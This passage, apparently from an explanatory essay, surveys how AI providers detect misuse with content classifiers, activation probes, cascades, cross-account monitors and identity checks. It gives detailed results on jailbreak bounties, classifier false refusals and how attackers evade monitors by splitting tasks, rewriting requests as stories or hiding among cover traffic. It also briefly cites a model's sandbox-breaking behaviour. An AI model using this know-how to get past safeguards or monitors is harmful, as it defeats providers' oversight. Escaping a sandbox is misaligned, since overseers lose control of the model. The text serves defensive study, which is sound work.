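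A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes example requests and answers for every category. Developers translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the subject in many forms. In one experiment, including the harmless examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40 per cent. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry gives both high scores, so the provider has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking students, and more attacks get through.

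In the 2025 design, one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer. After each token, the answer classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the model when this estimate passed a threshold. It had to act before the answer was complete because a provider can't take back text that the customer has already seen. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 1.17 per cent let out harmful information before the classifier stopped the answer.

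In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this pair of classifiers could miss an exchange whose meaning depended on the prompt and the answer together. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in the context of the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50 per cent more compute.

They then cut the cost with activation probes. A separate classifier has to process the whole text again, whereas a probe uses the activations, the numbers that the model computes anyway as it reads and writes. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

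P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*).

Here *x* is the list of activations at one token, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because a single token can produce an outlier score, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over neighbouring tokens. They estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

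A cascade runs the probe on every exchange and the larger classifier only on those the probe flags. If the probe uses *c*₁ compute per exchange, the classifier uses *c*₂, and the probe flags a share *e* of the traffic, the average compute per exchange is *c*₁ + *e* *c*₂. In Anthropic's system, *e* was about 5.5 per cent and the probe used almost no compute, so the cascade needed about one-eighteenth of the compute of running the classifier on everything. The probe can raise many false alarms, because each one only leads to another check, but harmful exchanges that it misses never reach the classifier.

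The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Their final system therefore averages the two scores for each suspicious exchange, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

### How well the weapons classifiers worked

The best-known results from 2025 come from two different systems, one of them a prototype that human attackers tested. Anthropic invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours. None of their 113 reports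 contained answers to all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's consumer site, far too much for a commercial product.

Sharma and colleagues tested the practical version, which covered only chemical weapons, with automated attacks. It blocked 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for a model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. It wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak for the first-generation classifiers.

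In the 2026 work, attackers tried to get a model to answer eight weapons questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
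| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate for the production system comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which the system scored without blocking anything. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on this system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running a model.

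The newer system clearly saves a lot of computation, but it is uncertain whether it is more robust than the earlier cascade. Even if the two were equally robust, there would be about an even chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

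The improvement in refusals depends on which system is the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87 per cent drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But its newer version of the two-classifier design refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic, and two other systems in the table refused less than the production system.

At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, a classifier blocks one request in 2,000. If only one request in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, at most one block in 500 is correct. Even a very good content classifier therefore has a base-rate problem. Supporters can reply that an honest customer loses only one answer when a request is wrongly blocked, rather than the whole account, as happens with a wrong ban.

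### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Requests for help with hacking are harder to judge because they resemble legitimate security work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's probes on this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their benign test prompts included ordinary coding requests and "hard negatives", harmless security questions that look like attacks. One example is a question about how hackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The attack prompts included known jailbreaks and requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

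The researchers compared the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to act as a classifier.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short benign security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
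| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. In Google's cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases, whether benign or harmful, and only the uncertain ones go to the language model. The probe and Flash together had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

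The probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary prompts, the closest figure here to how much it would raise the refusal rate on real traffic. If one request in 10,000 were an attack like the short ones in the test, about one in 78 of the probe's flags would be correct. Google would therefore need to check flagged requests further or respond mildly to each flag.

Very long prompts caused a separate problem, because a short harmful passage hardly changes a score averaged over the whole prompt. A simple probe that averaged its scores this way missed 99 per cent of the attacks in prompts of up to about a million tokens. Probes that relied on the highest-scoring token caught nearly all of these attacks, but one of them also flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts, because a longer text has more tokens that could score high by chance. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten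 tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of the ordinary long prompts.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers. Google's probe beat Flash on known jailbreaks, but it missed about twice as many of the rewritten attacks as Flash did. This result counts against a general claim that probes are harder to fool, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, because the companies tested different subjects and different probes. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

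### The same question from a defender and an attacker

A provider might receive this request: "Here is the configuration of a company's mail server. Could an outsider use it to read employees' messages, and how would I confirm that?" A security engineer could send it to find out whether her employer's server needs repair, and an intruder who has stolen the configuration file could send the same words and file.

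Imagine that 1,000 people send such a request, 990 of them defenders and 10 attackers. A classifier that reads only the text must give both groups' requests the same score. It can either allow the request, which gives all 10 attackers an answer, or block it, which denies one to all 990 defenders. Blocking half the requests at random would stop about 5 attackers and 495 defenders. The detection rate always equals the false positive rate, so *d*/*f* is 1, and the chance that a flagged sender is an attacker stays at 1 per cent.

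A better classifier would not help, because the request doesn't show whether the sender has permission to test the server. The engineer could say she has it, but so could the intruder. The operators in the espionage campaign against 30 organisations likewise claimed to work for security firms. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on difficult chemistry questions, but the text of those questions contained the information needed to judge them.

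The provider can still decide whether to answer such a question for anyone. Let *p* be the share of senders who are attackers, *H* the harm that an answer to an attacker would cause, and *B* the benefit of an answer to a defender. Blocking everyone does more good than harm when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

In the example, the harm would have to be more than 99 times the benefit. *H* should include only harm that the attacker couldn't have caused with other tools.

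Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its rules for its Fable 5 model, which divide security work into four categories. The classifiers should block "prohibited" uses such as ransomware, because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. They should allow benign work such as fixing known flaws. The two categories in between are "low-risk dual use", such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to test it. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack only in who is doing it and with what authorisation. It chose to block such work until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

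Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers also have a "safety margin", meaning that they are designed to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same ones, which suggests that *H* was small. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also raised more false alarms in routine coding.

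Later versions of Fable blocked fewer requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model's cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60 per cent less often per coding session than Fable 5's. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports a 55 per cent fall in blocked requests in early tests of Fable 5.2. Part of the drop in Fable 5.1 came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for vulnerabilities. A provider can reduce false alarms by changing its rules like this without getting any better at recognising attackers.

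### Split tasks and the gravest requests

A split task gets past a content classifier for a different reason. A classifier that scores each request separately flags the task only when at least one score reaches the threshold, so it can miss many weak signs that would be convincing together.

Suppose one sender in 10,000 is an attacker, and an attacker splits a task into 14 requests, each twice as common in attacks as in honest work. One such request raises the chance that its sender is an attacker to only about 2 in 10,000. No provider could block people on that evidence. If the provider could link all 14 requests, and each gave independent evidence, the odds that the sender was an attacker would rise by a factor of 2^14, or 16,384, which would bring the chance to about 62 per cent.

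An exchange classifier can use some of this evidence if the requests arrive in one conversation. Even then, Google's probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. If the attacker uses separate conversations or accounts, a classifier that sees only one of them cannot combine the evidence, however good it is at judging content.

A model can also review a whole conversation after answering. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each of its conversations for possible harm and assign each one a priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These figures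 measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't measure how much misuse both missed. Still, Anthropic has used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had not found.

Supporters of judging requests by content can accept these limits and still defend the approach for the most serious requests. Splitting a weapons project into separate requests avoids detection only if every necessary step can pass as ordinary work. Anthropic's chemical-weapons rules therefore cover the individual steps, from obtaining materials to delivering the agent. If even one necessary step has no plausible honest purpose, a classifier has a chance to stop the project there.

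Attackers may also get worse help when they disguise what they want. In the most successful reports from the 2025 bounty, attackers mainly reworded the questions to look harmless or got the model to produce very long answers that scored well in the automated grading. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude's accuracy on GPQA fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one attack and 32 per cent with another. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

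Anthropic thinks classifiers probably can't stop every jailbreak. It expects many minor jailbreaks and some that unlock a specific harmful ability. It aims to make serious ones hard to find and to fix them before malicious users discover them.

This defence is more convincing for chemical weapons than for cyberattacks. In the espionage campaign, each of the small technical jobs looked like legitimate security work, so a provider may not have been able to block any single step without also blocking honest testers. The defence also covers only dangers that someone has written rules for. Sharma and colleagues did not train their chemical-weapons classifier to detect plans for a bank robbery, for example. Each new subject needs its own rules and brings its own false alarms. Twenty classifiers that each blocked a different 0.05 per cent of requests would together block 1 per cent.

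Distillation is even harder for a content classifier to detect, because blocking prompts like the data-analyst one Anthropic published would also block requests from honest businesses.

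## The case for looking at patterns across requests and accounts

A distiller can easily write one prompt that would pass for a bank's or a marketing agency's, but making a hundred thousand prompts look like the work of unrelated customers is much harder. The prompts serve one aim, so their subjects repeat, and the people who write them reuse the ones that worked. Every account needs a way to pay, and a distiller with limited means ends up sharing payment methods across accounts. One piece of software may also send the requests for many accounts, which synchronises their timing. A provider can find these patterns only by comparing requests and accounts with one another.

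Anthropic looks for distillation in patterns across requests and accounts. In describing the February 2026 campaigns, it lists the signs of an attack as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. It uses behavioural fingerprinting to recognise an actor by patterns in timing, content, payment and technical data. Its investigators also sort other misuse by actor. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic gives each "Generative Threat Group" it tracks a separate label, which makes it easier to connect cases.

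An adversary can remove any of these traces. Moonshot used several kinds of account and several routes to Claude, and Anthropic found its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. But removing traces usually has drawbacks. Separate payment methods cost money, slower requests delay the project, and more varied prompts may yield worse training data. Supporters of pattern detection therefore need to show only that hiding a campaign makes it slower, more expensive or less useful, even if some campaigns can still be hidden.

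### From one client's queries to a window of traffic

The approach predates today's chatbots. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) wanted to protect image classifiers, models that name what a picture shows, from being copied. Copying such a model requires sending it many pictures. Copiers at the time had few real ones, so they made artificial ones by altering earlier pictures by a controlled amount.

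PRADA checks the pattern across a client's pictures, not whether any single picture is malicious. For each new picture, it measures the distance to the most similar earlier picture that the model put in the same class. Juuti and colleagues expected an honest client's distances to follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and a copier's artificial pictures to produce distances clustered around a few values. Once a client has produced more than 100 distances, PRADA calculates a score, *W*, between 0 and 1 for how well they fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if *W* falls below a threshold.

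With a threshold of 0.96, PRADA caught all three attacks tested on a model that reads handwritten digits, two of them within 130 queries, and raised no false alarms. On a model that recognises road signs, a threshold of 0.87 raised no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. A threshold of 0.94 caught all four, but it raised many false alarms on simulated self-driving cars, which send repeated pictures of the same sign as they approach it. The published false positive rate for that threshold, 0.1 per cent of 50-query batches, excludes the simulated cars.

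Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who knew exactly how PRADA worked would have to add at least three to ten dummy queries for every useful one to avoid detection. But PRADA analyzes each client alone, and they concede that an attacker with enough clients could evade it.

PRADA detected the way copiers made pictures in 2018, but later methods of copying did not leave the same traces. *D-ADD* (2025) describes PRADA as unsuitable for several of them, including one that sends natural images. On text, PRADA did no better than chance. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, found that PRADA's original version raised alarms on 51.6 per cent of honest users' query streams and 49.0 per cent of attackers'.

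Liu and colleagues' own detector, published in June 2026, looks for a more general signal by testing whether the mix of subjects and phrasing in a window of 1,500 queries differs from that of past benign traffic. The queries may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

A small language model first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places queries with similar meanings close together. The detector then compares the window, *X*, with an equally large batch of past benign queries, *Y*, by a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

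MMD²(*X*, *Y*) = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*).

Here *k* is the similarity of two queries, which is 1 if their embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as the embeddings get farther apart. The first mean covers all pairs of different queries within the window, the second covers all such pairs within the benign batch, and the third covers all pairs with one query from each. The measure adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets.

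Suppose the average similarity within benign traffic is 0.3. A window with the same mix of queries also averages 0.3, both internally and against the benign batch, so its score is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. A distiller's prompts might average 0.7 among themselves and 0.2 against the benign batch, which gives a score of 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.6 even if no single prompt looks strange.

The detector averages the window's score over 20 benign batches to reduce the effect of chance. It sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores it gets by comparing benign batches with each other. The provider so needs no examples of attacks, which is an advantage against a distiller it has never seen.

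Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of honest and attacking query sets. They also adapted older methods to the task, including PRADA and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries are from typical benign ones.

| Share of attack queries in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
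| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flagged one in seven benign windows. The MMD detector's threshold, set at the 95th percentile, should flag about 5 per cent of benign windows. Its actual false positive rate is lower, probably because a score averaged over 20 batches varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

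A service that receives 100 million requests a day would have about 67,000 windows of 1,500 requests each, and a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent would produce about 200 false alarms a day. That number is manageable, but each alarm covers a whole window. If a tenth of the requests in a flagged window belong to an attack, the other 1,350 come from honest customers, and the provider must work out which are which before it can act.

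Detection also depends on how requests are grouped into windows. If Alibaba's peak traffic were spread evenly over those 67,000 windows, it would make up 3 per cent of each, less than any share in the test. But if each window held requests from only one account, an Alibaba account would fill one within two days, since each sent some 850 requests a day. The accounts that OpenAI observed in July sent four prompts each and would never fill one. Using smaller windows sharply reduces detection, from 74.4 per cent at 1,500 queries to 1.2 per cent at 100 on a subset of the test, with a 5 per cent attack share.

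There is some evidence that evading the detector makes the attack less effective. In one test, with a model that classifies film reviews, attackers who chose more ordinary-looking queries lowered detection at the 5 per cent share from 84 to 70 per cent, but the accuracy of their copied model also fell, from 76 to 67 per cent. This was one attack on one simple task, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker might keep more of the accuracy.

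More worrying for a provider, the detector does worse when the provider's own records contain attack queries. When 1 per cent of the supposedly benign history was attack queries, detection at the 5 per cent share fell from about 60 to 31 per cent. At 5 per cent contamination, the detector flagged 63 per cent of honest windows, because clean traffic now differed from the history. A provider that has unknowingly served a distiller for months may have a history like this.

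### Linking the pieces of a split task

Misuse may take only a few requests, far too few to noticeably change a window of 1,500 requests. The alternative is to look for weak signs of harm and add them up. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how weak those signs are. They took difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse to answer, and used other models to turn each one into either jailbreaks or a set of smaller, harmless-looking questions. They did the same with questions on similar subjects that leading models do answer. A detector then had to tell from a single prompt whether the original question was one that models refuse or one that they answer.

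The result is an AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Detector | Jailbreaks | Split tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on examples of these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Even after training on the attacks it would face, the detector recognised split tasks only slightly better than the untrained version recognised jailbreaks. The test was demanding because the benign prompts covered the same sciences as the harmful ones, which makes it more informative than a test using benign prompts about everyday topics.

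Brown and colleagues then added a memory to the detector. For each user, it stored the 30 most suspicious of up to 400 prompts, and a language model judged them together. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, trained Llama Guard, so a provider gains much from memory only if the judging model can reason about the stored prompts. Storing the most suspicious prompts also worked better than storing the most recent ones, because cover traffic could push suspicious prompts out of a memory of recent ones. Cover traffic still lowered precision for every detector they tried.

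To find patterns in a user's past requests, a provider must know which requests came from that user. Brown and colleagues describe a fraud in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used AI models for each step, such as cover letters and interview answers. A provider could find that scheme only by comparing many users, since any job seeker might send each of those requests.

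*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a later project by the same lead author, drops the assumption of a single user. Its monitoring system works as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A second model then computes an embedding of the request and its context, and the system compares this with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar requests from any account. The request joins the nearest cluster, whose centre then shifts slightly towards it, or starts a new cluster if no centre is close enough.

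The system keeps the most suspicious entries in each cluster. It escalates a request if the request's own score is high but not high enough for a refusal, or if several moderately suspicious entries from other sessions have built up in the cluster. A language model then reads the request alongside the related entries and decides whether they are part of an attack. The system compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every earlier conversation, so about 99 per cent of requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

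For the test, the researchers built attacks in which one model was given the goal of a hacking exercise and assigned small engineering jobs to instances of a stronger model in separate accounts. They hid these conversations among records of coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
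|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Without memory | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Without memory | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Without memory | 85.0% | 9.01% |

To catch 85 per cent of campaigns at the higher ratio, the monitor without memory had to refuse more than twice as many honest conversations as the monitor with memory. The monitor with memory also caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier.

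The false positive rates are still high for a real service. In a stream with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 benign ones, a rate of 1.47 per cent means about 400 benign conversations are refused. If only one conversation in 10,000 belonged to an attack, the same rate would mean about 147 benign conversations refused for each attack conversation, whether or not the attack is caught. Brown and colleagues also report that the advantage of memory narrows as the benign background grows very large, and a provider's own traffic has a larger benign background than the test did.

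Six invited testers who fully knew how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it, making more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. The exercise led to two repairs. Pieces of one attack sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster held enough evidence, and the final version checks several related clusters for each request. Ambiguous requests had also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, so the system now removes duplicates and ranks the remaining entries by how suspicious they are.

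The testers' work also showed, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks. It did so because people who develop a jailbreak try variants of it, and the variants resemble each other even when the user ID changes. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Brown and colleagues expect that an attacker who works very hard to disguise a task can still complete part of it.

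### High scores and badly timed flags

A monitor can separate harmful conversations from benign ones very well and still flag the harmful ones at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues tested this on split tasks by checking whether the first flag fell within the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the attacker's goal. The table gives results for four monitors that used the same language model, each of which flagged at most 10 per cent of benign conversations.

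| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag within the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of all the tasks so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, read in context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a first model extracts | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Accepting flags up to four messages before the window improved the timing results by 14 to 27 percentage points. Even the figures in the last column are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same conversations they tested on. When they chose thresholds on separate data, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 points on average.

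An early flag does little harm if the provider responds by watching the account more closely instead of stopping the agent. That is the natural response for a system that collects evidence across accounts, so such a system doesn't need to pass a test as strict as the harm window.

The benchmark's 10 per cent limit on false positives is a bigger problem, because it is far too high for a large service. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent for Anthropic's classifiers against distillation. The benchmark's limit is about a hundred times as high, though the units may differ.

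AUC doesn't measure how well a monitor performs at such a low rate. A monitor might score 5 per cent of benign conversations as more suspicious than any attack, and every attack as more suspicious than the other 95 per cent. Its AUC would be 0.95, about the same as in the table, yet it would catch no attacks at any false positive rate below 5 per cent. Security testers could easily make up that 5 per cent, because their honest work looks like hacking. Pramod and colleagues warn against taking their AUC figures as evidence that these monitors are ready to control real traffic.

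Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports much better results in practice. Early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. However, like Anthropic's figures for banned accounts, this figure covers only the abuse that Anthropic recognises.

### Summarising use without reading every conversation

A provider that wants to find patterns has to analyse a great many private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system of the same name, which attempts to do this without having people read the conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. A program groups the descriptions by meaning, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Analysts can then browse thousands of groups, from broad subjects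 down to narrow ones. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. On nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known subjects, Clio identified the right categories with 94 per cent accuracy.

Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data remained in the groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on testing because formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how someone might extract private information from Clio's summaries, gives a group with fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one too small to keep.

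For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off Clio's size limits and final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. There is a good reason for this, since a rule that hides small groups to protect a business with 15 employees would also hide a campaign run from three accounts. But it means Clio's strongest privacy protections apply to research on how people use Claude, not to the search for abuse.

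Clio has found campaigns that no single conversation would have revealed. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. In another, many accounts used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play. Clio also led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it found some of these groups even though their wording varied too much for a search for matching text to catch them.

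The same method can reduce false alarms from content classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues looked for groups that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged but that a separate model rated harmless. They found people asking for help with their CVs, programmers with questions about networks and security, and Dungeons & Dragons players describing how much damage their characters' weapons did. A reviewer who saw one such flag might take it for an isolated mistake, but grouping the flags reveals a fault that developers can correct.

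Clio is no use for finding a single, rare case of extreme misuse, because it needs many similar conversations to form a group. It also excludes some customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. Clio groups past conversations in batches. Brown and colleagues, who built the stateful monitor, considered regrouping all earlier conversations this way but judged it too slow and expensive for live traffic.

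### Honest users who look like campaigns

Many honest customers send repetitive requests, and many use accounts that share payment methods and schedules. An insurer that runs 200,000 claims through one prompt overnight produces a large volume of narrow, repetitive traffic, as a distiller does. A company choosing between models may send each one thousands of test questions, have one model grade another's answers, and repeat the exercise on the day a new model comes out. An employer with 300 staff accounts may pay for all of them with one card, connect them through one network and give everyone the same prompt templates, and most of the staff will start work at about nine.

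The content of the requests doesn't reliably separate these customers from distillers either. According to Anthropic, MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, and honest companies pay for those too.

Tests of pattern detectors mostly leave such customers out. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the honest traffic came from public collections such as film reviews, news articles and questions about short texts. In most cases, the detector learned what was normal from one collection and was then tested on honest queries from the same collection. A real provider's history contains thousands of different uses, and new ones appear every day.

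If the insurer's claims average 0.7 in similarity among themselves and 0.2 against the provider's past traffic, the MMD formula gives the insurer's window a score of 0.6, the same as the distiller's. Looking at accounts separately keeps a large campaign from being hidden in the general traffic, but it also makes every customer with a single purpose look abnormal. The provider could instead compare each customer with its own past traffic, but a new customer has none, and an account that has distilled since its first day will look consistent.

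PRADA had the same problem with self-driving cars, whose pictures were related for an innocent reason. The stateful monitor's test was more realistic in one respect, because its background traffic included the work of coding agents. A provider would also have security firms as customers, whose staff run similar checks for many clients from many accounts. Those checks would produce the kind of clusters of moderately suspicious requests that the monitor escalates.

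Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a campaign, and that each of three signs (a shared card, synchronised timing and a repeated template) appears in 90 per cent of campaign accounts and 1 per cent of honest ones. If the signs occur independently within each group, 73 per cent of campaign accounts show all three, compared with one honest account in a million. An account with all three then has about a 99 per cent chance of belonging to a campaign. Combining the signs helps less than this if honest accounts that show one sign are also more likely to show the others.

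But in honest accounts the three signs often share one cause, an employer who set the accounts up. If the same 1 per cent of honest accounts show all three signs, an account that shows all three has only a 0.7 per cent chance of belonging to a campaign. The two calculations differ only in how the signs are distributed among honest customers. A provider can learn this distribution from its own records, but a researcher cannot estimate it from public test collections, which contain no data on payment cards or company networks.

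Supporters can reply that a pattern should lead to an investigation, and that a person should then decide what to do. Anthropic follows this rule with Clio. Staff review a suspicious group before they act, and the company does not ban accounts automatically because of the group they fall into. Review works well when the conversations are enough to show whether the use is benign, as they may be when dozens of accounts produce the same spam. It works less well for the insurer, because a reviewer could read all 200,000 of its requests and still not know whether it is processing claims or collecting examples to train its own model.

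## The case for checking who the user is

Supporters of identity checks argue that facts about the sender can reveal information missing from the text of the requests, and that a sender who has given a name has something to lose by lying. For example, a reviewer who cannot tell from 200,000 requests whether an insurer is processing claims can still find out who the insurer is. A real insurer has a registration number, a regulator and an address, and the provider knows whom to sue if the insurer turns out to be training a rival model.

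In the earlier example, 990 defenders and 10 attackers send the same question about a company's mail server, in identical words. Suppose the provider asks all the senders to prove that they work in security, and 891 defenders and 1 attacker can do so. Attackers then make up about 0.1 per cent of the verified senders and about 8 per cent of the rest. If answering an attacker does 100 times as much harm as answering a defender does good, a provider that cannot tell the senders apart should block all of them. With the check, it can answer the verified senders and block the rest, which helps 891 defenders and 1 attacker.

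The check helps only if attackers fail it more often than defenders do. If 9 of the 10 attackers passed, attackers would make up 1 per cent of both those who passed and those who failed, so the result would not help the provider tell attackers from defenders.

Checking who users are can also make a ban harder to get around. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to another pool of accounts. That would have been harder if each new account had to be registered in the name of a new person or company.

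### One party posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur studied this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers share work. These networks often store a file on several machines so that no single owner can destroy it, but this protection fails if one owner controls all the machines. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, two machines can prove that they are distinct only by doing something together that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in a limited time.

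Douceur proved that even with such tests, a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pose as ρ participants, rounded down. If the network tests newcomers at different times, the party can pose as any number of participants by reusing the same computer for each test.

Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, a group of *q* dishonest members can admit as many invented members as it likes. If the honest members don't coordinate, even one weak attacker can gain many identities. In a network of 1,000 honest members that requires 10 vouchers, the attacker can present a different identity to each of 100 groups of 10 and get all 100 accepted. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, a large network could prevent such Sybil attacks only under unrealistic conditions.

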